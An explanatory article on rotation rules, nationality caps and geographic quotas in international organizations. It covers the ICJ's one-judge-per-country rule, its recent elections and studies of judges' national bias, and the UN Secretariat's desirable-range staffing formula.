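# Rotation rules, nationality caps and geographic quotas in international organizations

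## The rules and what they are meant to prevent

International organizations such as the United Nations (UN), the World Bank and the European Union draw their officials from their member states, and many have rules about which states those officials come from and how long they serve. For example, a court may refuse to seat two judges of the same nationality, and a council may pass its chair from one country to the next every month. A "composition rule" is any rule on the nationality or turnover of the people who hold posts in an international organization.

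These rules are usually meant to guard against a dominant state, a member whose money, veto, territory or technology gives it more influence than others regardless of which posts its nationals hold. If its nationals also fill the offices, the other members may end up paying for an organization that one government runs. Anyone designing a joint international laboratory for advanced AI would face the same problem, and could draw on about a century of experience with these rules.

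That experience begins with the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which nearly had no international staff. Maurice Hankey, whom the Allied Powers had offered the post of Secretary-General, planned for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from home, who would take turns serving the League's Council. *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, by the second UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld (1961), describes how Eric Drummond, who became the League's first Secretary-General, built a single mixed staff instead. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, laid down the principles that no nation or group of nations "ought to have a monopoly" in supplying officials, and that officials, once appointed, served only the League.

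The two principles are in some tension, because if officials really do stop serving their home countries, it is not obvious why anyone should track their nationalities.

### Why governments care who holds a post

Formally, governments make decisions and officials carry them out. The League applied this strictly and told its secretariat to prepare the ground for decisions without suggesting what they should be. But even preparation gives officials influence, because they write many of the reports and first drafts that delegates debate, and these drafts determine much of what the debate is about. The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, gives officials a more explicit role than the League did. Article 99, in the United Nations' *Chapter XV*, lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace, which is a power to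 set the agenda.

Carrying out a decision can take as much judgment as making one. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized Hammarskjöld, in a single paragraph, to give the government of the Congo military assistance. That government then split into rival centres of power, each claiming to be the real government and each backed by different UN members. Hammarskjöld had to act even though the paragraph gave him little help in choosing between them.

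Officials also hire other officials, so one post can lead to more for the same country. They get an early look at draft budgets and inspection findings, and they learn which delegation is about to change its mind. An official who passes this home gives one government a head start on the rest. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee claimed that about a quarter of the Soviet nationals in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. A rival government had every reason to put the figure high, but the worry was reasonable. There is a milder version of this worry in ordinary aid work. Many organizations rely on local nationals to run projects in a member state, and Heinzel notes in *Divided loyalties* a persistent fear that these employees will be torn between employer and country.

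An official's nationality can affect their work even when they are loyal to the organization. Someone trained in the French treasury or the Japanese foreign ministry brings its habits to the job, perhaps without noticing. The UN General Assembly gave this as a reason for wide recruitment in its first resolution on the subject, in 1947. It wanted to avoid "undue predominance of national practices" in the Secretariat's work, according to the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018).

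Governments act as if posts in international organizations are worth having. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, argue that populist leaders prefer political appointees to experts in these organizations, partly because appointees give them more control. Parizek and Stephen (2021), in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, identify two motives besides control, which are a shared interest in a secretariat that works well and a concern for legitimacy. A skewed staff list therefore does not by itself prove that a powerful state has captured the office, because the organization may have needed people with scarce skills, most of whom were trained by a few countries.

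### Four kinds of rule

Composition rules come in four main kinds.

- Rotation passes a post or a vote from one country, region or person to the next after a fixed time. The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates by the month, and Latvia held it in November 2026, according to People's Daily's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).
- A nationality cap limits how many members of a body may come from one country. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, allows one judge per country.
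- A quota or target range sets the number of posts that each state's nationals should hold. The UN Secretariat has "desirable ranges" of this sort for part of its staff.
- A secondment rule governs the loan of employees by governments to an organization, with a return expected. It may limit their number, their length of stay or the work they do. Hammarskjöld thought that serious strain would set in if such short-term officials made up more than about a third of the staff.

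Unwritten custom serves some of the same purposes as the formal rules, but it can also work against those purposes. For example, a reserved post is a senior job that by custom goes repeatedly to nationals of one country.

Many UN rules allocate seats by region instead of by country. The United Nations' *Groups of Member States* explains that states formed the regional groups to distribute seats in UN bodies equitably. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists the members of the five groups. For elections, the African and Asia-Pacific groups have 54 members each, the Latin American and Caribbean group has 33, the Western European and other states group has 29, and the Eastern European group has 23. The United States formally belongs to none of them but is counted with the Western group in elections.

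The Security Council's rotation rule binds most states but exempts the strongest. Five of the fifteen members hold permanent seats and vetoes: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten seats are divided among the regional groups for two-year terms. According to the Asia Pacific Forum, the General Assembly elects five of the ten each year, and a state finishing its term cannot immediately serve another. That leaves 188 states competing for five openings a year. If seats rotated evenly, each state would serve a two-year term about once every 38 years.

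### Articles 100 and 101 of the Charter

Two articles of the Charter govern the UN's staff. Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise not to try to influence them. Both duties are necessary because an official who never asks for instructions may still get a phone call from their home government, and may need a job there later.

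Article 101 of the UN Charter ranks two aims in hiring. The "paramount consideration" is to secure "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity". Second, the UN must pay "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. A strong candidate from a country with many officials should therefore be chosen over a weak one from a country with none, but geography can decide between two good candidates. The Charter contains no numbers, so every later target for a country's share of posts is an interpretation of "due regard".

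Hammarskjöld read the geographical clause narrowly, arguing that it called for an international staff and that nobody had ever treated it as a call for political or ideological representation. The early record mostly supports him. In 1945 the commission preparing the UN's first session considered a proposal to require a government's consent before the UN hired one of its nationals. The sponsor said this would only help governments trust the staff. A large majority rejected the proposal because it would have given governments a way to put pressure on the Secretary-General.

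Governments still put pressure on their own nationals in the secretariat. In 1952 and 1953, US authorities ran highly publicized investigations into the loyalty of Americans at UN headquarters. The Secretary-General held that dismissing someone on a government's mere suspicion, when it withheld the evidence, would amount to taking instructions from that government, which Article 100 forbids. According to Hammarskjöld, the US government came to accept this in its procedures. He had an interest in presenting it that way, because he gave the lecture while the Soviet Union was attacking him for bias in the Congo.

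Hammarskjöld began by quoting the blunter view of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that there are neutral countries but "there are no neutral men". In a press conference two weeks later, Hammarskjöld partly agreed. He said that everyone worth anything has convictions, but that a person of integrity can still act neutrally.

If Hammarskjöld was right, a mixed staff is useful mainly for its breadth of experience and the trust it earns, and an uneven one is a modest problem. If Khrushchev was right, Article 100 has almost no force, and the only protection against biased officials is to have officials with different biases watch each other. Composition rules make sense on either view, but Khrushchev's would justify much stricter ones, including quotas that override competence. Deciding between the two views requires evidence on how officials and judges behave when their own country has something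 at stake, because the text of the Charter can't settle the question.

### Where a dominant state gets its influence

Posts are one source of influence among several, and composition rules leave most of the others alone.

| Source of influence | What a state can do with it | Do composition rules act on it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and vetoes | Carry or block a decision | Only where the vote itself rotates |
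| Money | Fund, withhold, or pay only for favoured programmes | No |
| Power over appointments | Help choose the people at the top | They can narrow the field, but the same states still choose |
| Posts | Have its nationals draft, manage and hire | Yes |
| Information | Know more than other members, or know it sooner | Only what would have come through its nationals in the office |
| Hosting | Control the territory, and much of the access, around the headquarters | No |

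The 2026 contest to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General shows that holding the Security Council presidency gives a state less power than a veto. Under Article 97 the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto, whoever holds the presidency. On 30 November the Council held its tenth straw poll, an informal test of support for the candidates. Latvia's ambassador, as president for the month, announced that the poll had taken place. The Council still had not agreed on a name on 4 December, as ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported.

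Dominant states can also argue from the Charter's ranking of criteria. In October, Massoud (2026) reported in *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* that an American envoy thought neither rotation nor gender should decide the choice. Taken at face value, this view applies Article 101's order of priorities to the choice of Secretary-General. It would also suit any state with a veto, because regional rotation narrows the field before vetoes come into play, and the permanent members would have more choice without it.

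Governments also influence appointments below the top job. Meron (1982) traced how the Secretary-General's independent power to appoint senior staff had eroded, even though the UN Charter gives him alone the power to appoint staff. A cap on the number of British directors, for example, does little about this if the British government still has a large say in choosing them.

A composition rule can itself take money into account. In the formula behind the UN's desirable ranges, a state's contribution to the budget carries 55 per cent of the weight, according to the 2018 United Nations assessment, so a state that pays more gets a higher target. Whatever its merits, such a rule partly reproduces the inequality that a reader might expect it to correct.

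The host state's role is easy to overlook. The loyalty investigations of the 1950s involved the United States, where the staff lived and worked, and a cap on the number of American officials would not have changed that.

### Telling dilution from redistribution

A composition rule can therefore change who holds posts as intended without changing who has power. Dilution is a real fall in a dominant state's influence over decisions, while redistribution is a change in who holds posts that leaves that influence untouched. Suppose a dominant state loses the directorship of a department to a close ally whose government wants the same things. The staff list looks more balanced, but if the department carries on as before, the change is only redistribution. If the new director drops a programme that the dominant state had wanted, and the state can't get it back, there has been some dilution.

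To tell which has happened in a given case, one has to know how the rule changed who held posts, how it changed decisions, and what would have happened without it. People tend to skip the last part. Suppose a state's nationals hold 20 per cent of senior posts when a cap comes in and 12 per cent ten years later. If many new members joined in the meantime, the share might have fallen to 14 per cent without the cap, which would then explain only two of the eight points. UN membership, for example, grew from 159 states at the start of 1988 to 193 by 2017. Conversely, a rule can appear to have had no effect because a state's share stayed flat for decades, when the rule may have stopped it from rising.

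There is far better evidence on who holds posts than on how the holders affect decisions. Each post has one holder with a recorded nationality, and organizations publish the totals. The United Nations, for example, reports the make-up of its Secretariat to a tenth of a percentage point, and has reported that developing countries' share of staff at director level and above rose over five years. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how much those directors changed what the UN did.

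Such a figure would be hard to produce even with full access to the files. A state may get its way because it pushed, or because everyone else already agreed. When all sides expect a veto, nobody may bother to write the draft that would provoke it, which leaves no record in the archive. Posts may also be a result of influence, because the states that win them often had the money and diplomats to win other things too. Researchers therefore have to use recorded decisions, such as votes or the terms of a loan, and test whether nationality predicts them. Courts are among the better places to do this. The International Court of Justice, for example, publishes how each judge voted, and every judge's nationality is public.

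## The International Court of Justice: one judge per country

The International Court of Justice, which sits in The Hague, decides legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. It can have no more than one judge from any country, regardless of the country's population.

### The written rules

Under Article 3 of its Statute, which is part of the UN Charter, the Court has fifteen members, "no two of whom may be nationals of the same State". A person with two nationalities counts as a national of the country where he "ordinarily exercises civil and political rights", which is roughly the one where he lives and votes. Without this test, a government could gain a second judge if a friendly state put forward someone who held both countries' passports.

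Under Article 2, judges are elected "regardless of their nationality". Under Article 9, the voters should make sure that the bench as a whole represents the main forms of civilization and the principal legal systems of the world. The Statute does not define these or assign seats to them, so governments had to work out the shares themselves, as they did with the Charter's "due regard" to geography.

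The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the judges, voting separately but at the same time. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both, which is 97 of 193 states in the Assembly and 8 of 15 in the Council. Article 10 treats permanent and other Council members alike in this vote, so the permanent members cannot veto a candidate for judge, although they can veto a candidate for Secretary-General.

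According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Electing ICJ Judges* (2026), when five seats are open, the General Assembly and the Security Council must each end up with exactly five candidates with a majority. If six candidates get a majority in one body, that body votes again on all of them. If the two bodies choose different people, both keep voting. After three meetings, either body can ask for a joint conference of six members to propose names. If the conference fails, the judges already elected fill the seat.

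Judges serve nine-year terms and can be re-elected, with elections for five seats every three years. Only the other judges can dismiss a judge, and they must be unanimous, so no government can recall one. A government still has some influence over a judge who needs its support to win a second term.

Under Article 31, a judge keeps the right to sit when their own country is a party to a case, and the other party may appoint a judge for that case. If neither party has a national on the bench, each may appoint one. These "ad hoc" judges vote on equal terms with the rest, so a full bench can have up to seventeen members. They are exempt from the nationality cap, since Article 3 is not among the conditions that Article 31 sets for them. When Romania sued Ukraine over their Black Sea boundary, Ukraine appointed the Frenchman Jean-Pierre Cot, although the Court already had a French judge.

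*An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) traces the idea of national representation on the bench to the committee that drafted the statute of the League of Nations' court in 1920. One member, Lord Phillimore, wanted both parties to have a national representative among the judges, partly to protect their interests and partly to help the other judges understand specialized points. The drafters wanted independent judges but also gave each side a judge of its own in case independence failed, which was a compromise between the two views of neutrality that Hammarskjöld and Khrushchev would later defend.

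### Seats by custom

Article 9 sets no regional shares, so governments divided the seats by unwritten agreement. *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2004) listed the shares at that time as five seats for the Western group, three each for Africa and Asia, and two each for Latin America and Eastern Europe. Each permanent member of the Security Council could expect one of its group's seats.

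The same study counted how long each country had had a judge in the Court's first 58 years. The United States had one for all 58, France for 57, and Britain and Russia for 56 each. China had one for only 39 years, because it had no judge between 1967 and 1985. Together these five permanent members of the Security Council had 266 of the 870 judge-years, or about 31 per cent, while the cap allowed them at most a third. Indonesia, Turkey, South Korea and South Africa had never had a permanent judge.

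Custom therefore nearly guaranteed the strongest states a judge, although the formal rule only limited each country to one. The customary regional groupings were also flexible. An information officer at the Court told Posner and de Figueiredo's research assistant that Jordan had counted as an African country until 1999, when it suddenly counted as an Asian one. That allowed a Jordanian judge to succeed a Sri Lankan.

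The permanent members' guarantee failed for Britain in 2017. On 9 November the General Assembly and the Security Council agreed on four judges after five rounds and postponed the vote on the fifth, as UN News' *Four judges elected to International Court of Justice* reported. Two sitting judges remained in the race, and Christopher Greenwood of Britain kept winning a majority in the Council while Dalveer Bhandari of India kept winning one in the Assembly. Britain withdrew Greenwood on 20 November, and from February 2018 the Court had no British judge. The regional shares also changed, because a Lebanese candidate had already won one of the other four seats, and Asia and the Western group now had four judges each.

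Russia lost its seat in November 2023, this time because its candidate fell short in the Security Council. Kirill Gevorgian, the sitting Russian judge, needed eight votes and got 6, 5, 6, 6 and 5 in five successive rounds, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Elects Five Judges to International Court of Justice*. The rounds continued because six other candidates had each reached eight votes and only five seats were open, until Egypt's candidate slipped to seven. Russia's place went to Romania, so Eastern Europe kept its two seats, whereas Britain's had gone to another region.

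A veto would have saved both judges, but Article 10 does not allow one in these elections. The written rule had always made these defeats possible, though for decades the other states had chosen not to use it.

### The election of 3 November 2026

Two unscheduled elections in 2025 suggested that the regional shares still had some influence. In May, Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan replaced Nawaf Salam, who had left to become prime minister of Lebanon. In November, Phoebe Okowa of Kenya replaced a Somali judge who had resigned. All four candidates for that seat were African.

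In the second round, the Security Council gave Charles Jalloh of Sierra Leone 8 votes and Phoebe Okowa of Kenya 6, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Elects Phoebe Okowa of Kenya to International Court of Justice*. The General Assembly preferred Okowa by 104 votes to 61 in its third round, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Phoebe Okowa of Kenya to International Court of Justice*. Both bodies then voted again, and Okowa won the Assembly by 106 to 79 and the Council by 8 to 7.

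Okowa and Hmoud had to stand again a year later, when the terms they had taken over were about to end. The other three seats belonged to judges from France, India and Brazil, all of whom were leaving. Britain nominated Dapo Akande, a Nigerian-British professor. *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, pointed out that Britain could return only at another region's expense, because France would by custom keep its seat and no other Western seat was open.

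Nine candidates competed. The first round went as follows.

| Candidate | Country | Assembly (97 needed) | Council (8 needed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rena Lee | Singapore | 151 | 13 | Elected |
| François Alabrune | France | 146 | 13 | Elected |
| Dapo Akande | United Kingdom | 129 | 11 | Elected |
| Phoebe Okowa | Kenya | 117 | 6 | Elected in round three |
| Mahmoud Hmoud | Jordan | 106 | 10 | Elected |
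| Jin-Hyun Paik | South Korea | 92 | 7 | Withdrew |
| Charles Jalloh | Sierra Leone | 82 | 5 | Withdrew |
| Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez | Ecuador | 73 | 9 | Withdrew |
| Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza | Peru | 5 | 0 | Lost in round three |

The Assembly and the Council had each given five candidates the required majority, but only the Assembly had chosen Okowa and only the Council had chosen Vázquez-Bermúdez. In the second round, Vázquez-Bermúdez fell to 3 votes in the Council, while the two African candidates took 10 between them. EJIL: Talk! concludes that his earlier lead there had come mostly from a split African vote, although it had briefly suggested that the Council wanted to keep Brazil's seat in Latin America. In the Assembly, Okowa led the second round with 89 votes, followed by Paik with 40 and by Jalloh and Vázquez-Bermúdez with 30 each.

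Nobody had won, and the candidates from Sierra Leone, Ecuador and South Korea then withdrew, according to the Xinhua report *联合国新选出5名国际法院法官* (尚, 2026). That left Okowa facing the Peruvian candidate, who had started the day with five votes in the Assembly and none in the Council. Okowa won the third round.

The ballots were secret, but the totals show the minimum number of states that voted for both the French candidate, Alabrune, and the British candidate, Akande. Each Council member could vote for up to five people. Alabrune got 13 votes and Akande 11, which makes 24 votes from 15 members, so at least nine members voted for both. At most five of those nine can have been permanent members. In the Assembly, where 191 states cast valid ballots, at least 84 states voted for both (146 + 129 − 191). Many states without a permanent seat were therefore willing to give two of the permanent members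 a judge each.

Many states were also content for Asia to keep its fourth seat. According to a calculation on EJIL: Talk!, at least 79 states voted for two or more of the three Asian candidates. The three received 349 votes in total, 158 more than if each of the 191 states had voted for just one of them. Each state could add at most two extra votes by voting for all three, so at least 79 states must have cast the extra 158.

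Asia kept four seats and Britain returned to the court, so Latin America lost a seat. The five winners take office on 6 February 2027, according to Xinhua's *5 jurists elected judges of Int'l Court of Justice* (2026), and join ten judges whose terms end in 2030 or 2033.

| Regional group | Member states | Seats by custom, 2004 | Seats from February 2027 | Countries with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
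| African | 54 | 3 | 3 | Kenya, South Africa, Uganda |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 3 | 4 | China, Japan, Jordan, Singapore |
| Eastern European | 23 | 2 | 2 | Romania, Slovakia |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 2 | 1 | Mexico |
| Western European and others | 29 | 5 | 5 | Australia, France, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council will have a judge, and the other eleven judges will come from the other 188 UN member states. A Western state is five to six times as likely to have a judge as a Latin American one. The limit of one judge per country does not correct this imbalance because it does not restrict how many judges come from each region.

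### Do judges vote for their own country?

Testing a judge for bias directly is hard because it requires knowing the right answer to the case. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, avoided this problem by comparing judges with each other. Unbiased judges can still disagree, but a judge from country X should be no more likely to vote for X than a judge from country Y is.

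The 2004 draft of the study covered the 56 cases since 1946 in which the judges had voted on questions of substance. Judges with no tie to a party voted for it about half the time. Judges voted for their own country, or the one that had appointed them, 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

Ma and Guo repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2016, when 18 of the Court's 32 cases reached a substantive vote. They coded each vote by whether the judge supported the main requests of the applicant, the state that brought the case. Judges who came from the applicant state, or whom it had appointed, voted for it 15 times out of 17 (88 per cent), compared with 119 out of 235 (51 per cent) for judges with no tie to either side. Judges with the same ties to the respondent voted for it 16 times out of 18 (89 per cent), compared with 49 per cent for unconnected judges.

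Ad hoc judges account for nearly all of this gap. Of the 35 judges with a tie to a party over the twelve years, 33 were ad hoc, and 29 of those voted for the state that had appointed them. The other four joined a unanimous bench in ruling against their appointing state on the main claim.

The sample therefore includes only two permanent judges, who are the ones the cap governs. One was German and the other Japanese, and both voted for their own countries. An older count by Il Ro Suh, which Ma and Guo cite, covers both world courts from 1922 to 1967. About 91 per cent of ad hoc judges supported their governments, compared with about 70 per cent of permanent judges. If that difference still holds, nationality only partly explains how judges vote, and the way they get the job also matters a good deal.

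Ma and Guo explain how judges could favour the governments that appoint them without being disloyal to the law. A government with a free choice will look for someone whose legal opinions already favour its side, and that judge can vote sincerely and still be predictable. Whether the judge is sincere or disloyal may not matter much to anyone designing an institution, because the government gets a reliable vote either way. But it does affect the remedy, since stricter oaths of independence won't help if the bias comes from the appointment.

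One of several proposed reforms would let ad hoc judges speak but not vote. Ma and Guo reject this because they think the other judges would stop listening to the ad hoc judges. Another would have each state file a list of three names before any dispute arises, and the Court's registry would take the first one available. That seems more promising, since a government choosing in advance can't match the judge to the case.

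Kirchmair (2022), in *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism*, proposes that permanent judges step aside whenever their own country is a party. Kirchmair argues that this would make ad hoc judges unnecessary and even impossible, because the other side would have no national judge to offset. However, Article 31 of the Statute seems to prevent this, since it allows each party to appoint a judge when neither has one on the bench. One judge stepping aside could therefore lead to two ad hoc judges. The proposal would work only if the parties agreed not to appoint anyone or if states amended the Statute.

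### Judges whose country is not in the case

Judges' bias towards their own countries may have little effect on the result. If each party has one judge who reliably votes for it, the two votes cancel out and the other judges decide. A dominant state would gain far more if judges from friendly countries also tended to side with it.

The evidence is less settled on whether judges favour states that resemble their own. Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges favoured states with similar wealth to their own, and states with a similar political system. They found only weak evidence that region or military alliance mattered. Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth or democracy in the later period. They suggest that the end of the Cold War may have changed the pattern, but their data set was also four or five times smaller, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They could not obtain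 the earlier study's raw data to check.

They did find an effect of language, though it looks fragile. Judges from countries that shared the respondent's main language voted for the respondent 11 times out of 14, while other judges did so 47 per cent of the time. Sharing the applicant's language seemed to have the opposite effect, with 7 votes out of 16. Their calculation also pools votes from different cases without adjusting for each case's merits. If a few respondents with a strong legal position happened to face several judges who shared their language, the result would look like bias.

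Two later works find broader alignments. The dissertation *Birds of a Feather*, which covers 1946 to 2015, concludes that judges vote closely with colleagues from countries in the same region or military alliance, contrary to earlier research. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, uses all non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale, with those who often vote together close to each other. The judges' positions match fairly well with those of their home countries, which earlier researchers had estimated from votes in the UN General Assembly. The main division on the Court, as in the Assembly, is between pro-Western and anti-Western positions, and judges from more pro-Western countries are less likely to favour an anti-Western state in a dispute.

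This is probably the best evidence that nationality matters beyond a judge's own country, because it measures political alignment directly instead of using income or language as a proxy. But the scale is built on divided votes, so it leaves out the cases in which Chinese, American and Ugandan judges all agreed. It also can't separate politics from training. Lawyers who learned international law in Paris may read a treaty differently from lawyers who learned it in Beijing, even without any influence from their governments.

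The results of all these studies also depend on which disputes reach the Court, and states strongly influence that selection. A state can be sued only if it has consented, whether for the particular dispute, in a treaty, or through a general declaration accepting compulsory jurisdiction. By 2004 only 64 states had made such a declaration, many with reservations. States had filed 103 cases, and about half ended before any decision on the substance. The Soviet Union and its satellites never brought a case, and the United States' attempts to sue them failed.

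Judges with a tie to a party and judges without one heard the same cases, so this selection does not explain the gap between them. It does limit how far the finding can be generalized, because the disputes in which a great power would press its judge hardest are the least likely to appear in the data. Bias in those disputes could be worse than the studies suggest, but researchers lack the cases to test this.

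### What a cap of one achieves

The Court decides by a majority of the judges present. On a bench of fifteen, one judge's vote changes the result only when the other fourteen split seven to seven. If each of those fourteen were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, they would split evenly in C(14,7)/2¹⁴ of cases, or about 21 per cent. The same method gives the chance that a group of judges who always vote together could change the result by switching sides.

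| Judges voting together | Chance that they decide the case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 89% |

Real judges agree far more often than they would if they voted by coin flip, so all of these figures are too high. But they still suggest that a state with three loyal judges would have roughly three times the influence of a state with one. The cap of one judge per country prevents this.

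It is less clear whether the cap changes who gets elected. The permanent members held 31 per cent of judge-years, close to the third that the cap allowed them. The cap may have kept them from winning more seats, or perhaps the Assembly would never have elected a second American or a second Russian anyway.

The table also shows that the cap limits judges by nationality but not by alliance. Article 3 allows five judges from five different countries whether those countries are allies or rivals. The Western group will have five judges from February 2027. Dyevre's results suggest that they lean the same way more often than they would by chance, though nothing in the research suggests that they vote as a single block.

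Although no country can have more than one of the fifteen judges, the President has more influence than the others. The judges elect a President from among themselves every three years, and the next election is in February 2027. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *First Among Equals* (2026), the President guides the private deliberations and, unless dissenting, sits on the committee that drafts the judgment. The President also has a casting vote in a tie. Ties are possible because a full bench with one ad hoc judge has sixteen members.

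Britain's nine years without a judge give some idea of how much a single seat matters. In February 2019 the Court advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had to end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. The only dissenter, the American judge, thought the Court should have declined to answer. A British judge could have made the vote thirteen to two and might have softened the reasoning during the secret deliberations, but could hardly have reversed the result.

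In disputes between states, a missing seat matters even less, because a state without a judge of its own can appoint one for the case. Russia has had that right since it lost its permanent judge. But a state without a permanent judge loses influence over other countries' cases, in which the Court develops law that will later apply to everyone. This loss is gradual, and no study has measured it.

Dominant states have mostly protected themselves by avoiding the Court's jurisdiction. France withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in the 1970s, after the Court took up a case against it without its consent. The United States did the same in the 1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels there. Both countries had a judge on the Court at the time. By 2004 Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that still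 accepted compulsory jurisdiction.

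## UN staff: target ranges for each member state

The UN Secretariat, which works under the Secretary-General, is too large for the limit of one post per country that works for a court with fifteen judges. It had 35,231 staff from 191 countries at the end of 2024, according to the United Nations' *Состав Секретариата* (2025), the Secretary-General's yearly report on staffing. For some of these jobs, each member state has a desirable range for the number of its nationals, with a lower and an upper limit. The ranges guide recruiters but don't reserve any particular post for a country, and the UN can keep hiring from a state that is above its upper limit.

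### From one factor to three

The UN introduced the ranges in 1948, after the General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to find staff from countries that had none. According to the United Nations assessment of 2018, the ranges depended until 1962 only on how much each state paid into the regular budget, which all members have to fund. In December 1962 the Assembly added population and membership as factors. The membership factor gives every state a share simply for belonging. Many newly independent countries had joined by then, and most of them paid very little.

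The Assembly kept changing the weights for the next 25 years. In 1986 it asked for calculations that would bring the weights for membership and payment closer to equal. On 21 December 1987 it adopted resolution 42/220 A, which set the weights at 40 per cent for membership, 55 per cent for payment and 5 per cent for population. Those weights still apply.

Successive Secretaries-General have proposed alternatives since 1991, without success. A working group of delegates reported in 1993 that it could not agree on any conclusions. A later proposal would have rewarded states that send troops and police to UN operations. The 2018 version would have shifted half of the weight given to payment to this new factor. Bangladesh's range would have risen from 7–16 posts to 76–102, and Japan's would have fallen from 172–233 to 90–122. Given the size of these changes, it's not surprising that the Assembly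 kept the existing weights.

### How the formula works

The calculation starts from the number of geographical posts, which are the posts that count towards the ranges. Rounded down to the nearest hundred, this number is the "base figure". It was 2,700 in 1988 and 3,600 at the end of 2017. The midpoint of a state's range is:

midpoint = base × (0.40 ÷ number of member states + 0.05 × share of population + 0.55 × share of regular budget)

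Population here means the state's share of the combined population of all members. Under the 1987 rules, the range extends above and below the midpoint by 15 per cent or 4.8 posts, whichever is greater, and the upper limit must be at least 14 posts.

The figure of 4.8 is based on the 1988 membership of 159 states. An equal share of 40 per cent of 2,700 posts was about 6.8 posts per state. Subtracting the minimum lower limit of two posts, which the Assembly had set earlier, gives 4.8.

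The table applies the formula to the United States and Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, using the 2017 base of 3,600 posts and 193 members. The United States paid 22 per cent of the regular budget and Tuvalu paid 0.001 per cent. The United States had about 4.3 per cent of the world's population.

| Step | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: 1,440 ÷ 193 | 7.46 | 7.46 |
| Population: 180 × share | 7.81 | 0.00 |
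| Payment: 1,980 × share | 435.60 | 0.02 |
| Midpoint | 450.87 | 7.48 |
| Margin on each side | 67.63 | 4.80 |
| Desirable range | 383–519 | 3–14 |
| Nationals who counted | 360 | 0 |

For Tuvalu, 15 per cent of the midpoint is 1.1 posts, so the minimum margin of 4.8 applies. That puts the top of the range at 12.3, which the rules then raise to 14. Tuvalu was one of 99 states with a range of 3 to 14.

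The UN calls a state "unrepresented" if none of its nationals count toward its range, "underrepresented" if some do, but fewer than its lower limit, and "overrepresented" if more do than its upper limit. In 2017, Tuvalu was unrepresented, and the United States was underrepresented, with 360 officials, 23 below its lower limit.

### Large payers get more posts

At the 2017 base, each extra percentage point of the regular budget that a state paid added 19.8 posts to its midpoint, while each extra percentage point of population added 1.8. Japan had about a tenth of India's population but paid about thirteen times as much, so its midpoint was 202 posts, compared with 54 for India.

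To see how much the choice of factors matters, we can recalculate the midpoints with each factor alone.

| Basis for sharing 3,600 posts | United States | Japan | India | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Population only | 156 | 63 | 639 | under 1 |
| Payment only | 792 | 348 | 27 | under 1 |
| Actual formula | 451 | 202 | 54 | 7 |

Whether the formula restrains dominant states depends on what it is compared with. The American target is 43 per cent lower than it would be if based only on financial contributions, as targets were before 1962. But it is still almost three times what the United States would get by population, and 24 times an equal share.

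The formula gives the five permanent members of the Security Council high targets as a group because most of them pay large contributions. It takes no account of their vetoes. In 2017 their midpoints added up to 925 posts, or 26 per cent of the total, close to the 25 per cent of counted posts that their nationals actually held.

The ranges also give a junior analyst the same weight as a director. A state could reach its lower limit entirely with junior staff, who have much less say over what the UN does. In 2005 and 2010, the Secretariat drew up versions that weighted posts by salary, but the Assembly adopted neither. Separate rules cover the nationality of senior officials.

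### Most staff do not count

In 2017 the ranges covered only 3,074 of about 37,900 staff, or roughly one in twelve. An official counted only if the regular budget funded their post and it was in the Professional category or higher. This excluded all support staff and everyone paid from peacekeeping budgets or voluntary contributions, including junior officers funded by donor governments. The ranges also excluded translators and other language staff, who enter through competitive examinations open to every nationality. Staff on temporary contracts did not count, even in geographical posts.

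As a result, a state can be underrepresented while many of its nationals work for the UN. In 2017, Russia had 43 officials who counted toward its target range, 18 fewer than its lower limit. Another 303 Russians worked in Professional or higher jobs that did not count. Translators and interpreters probably explain part of this, since Russian is an official UN language. The United States had 360 officials who counted and another 859 in Professional or higher jobs that did not.

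These exclusions don't seem to hide a much larger share for the five permanent members, which supplied 27 per cent of the professionals outside the count and 25 per cent of those inside it. But the American share was smaller outside the count (9 per cent) than inside it (12 per cent), while the French share was larger outside (7 per cent) than inside (5 per cent).

The source of funding may matter more. Voluntary contributions paid for 26 per cent of the Secretariat's staff at the end of 2024, up from 22 per cent in 2020, according to the United Nations staffing report. In five of the ten largest departments and offices, they paid for at least 60 per cent of staff. Donors often give this money for particular projects, so a government can help decide which work gets done and how many people do it without affecting its standing under the ranges.

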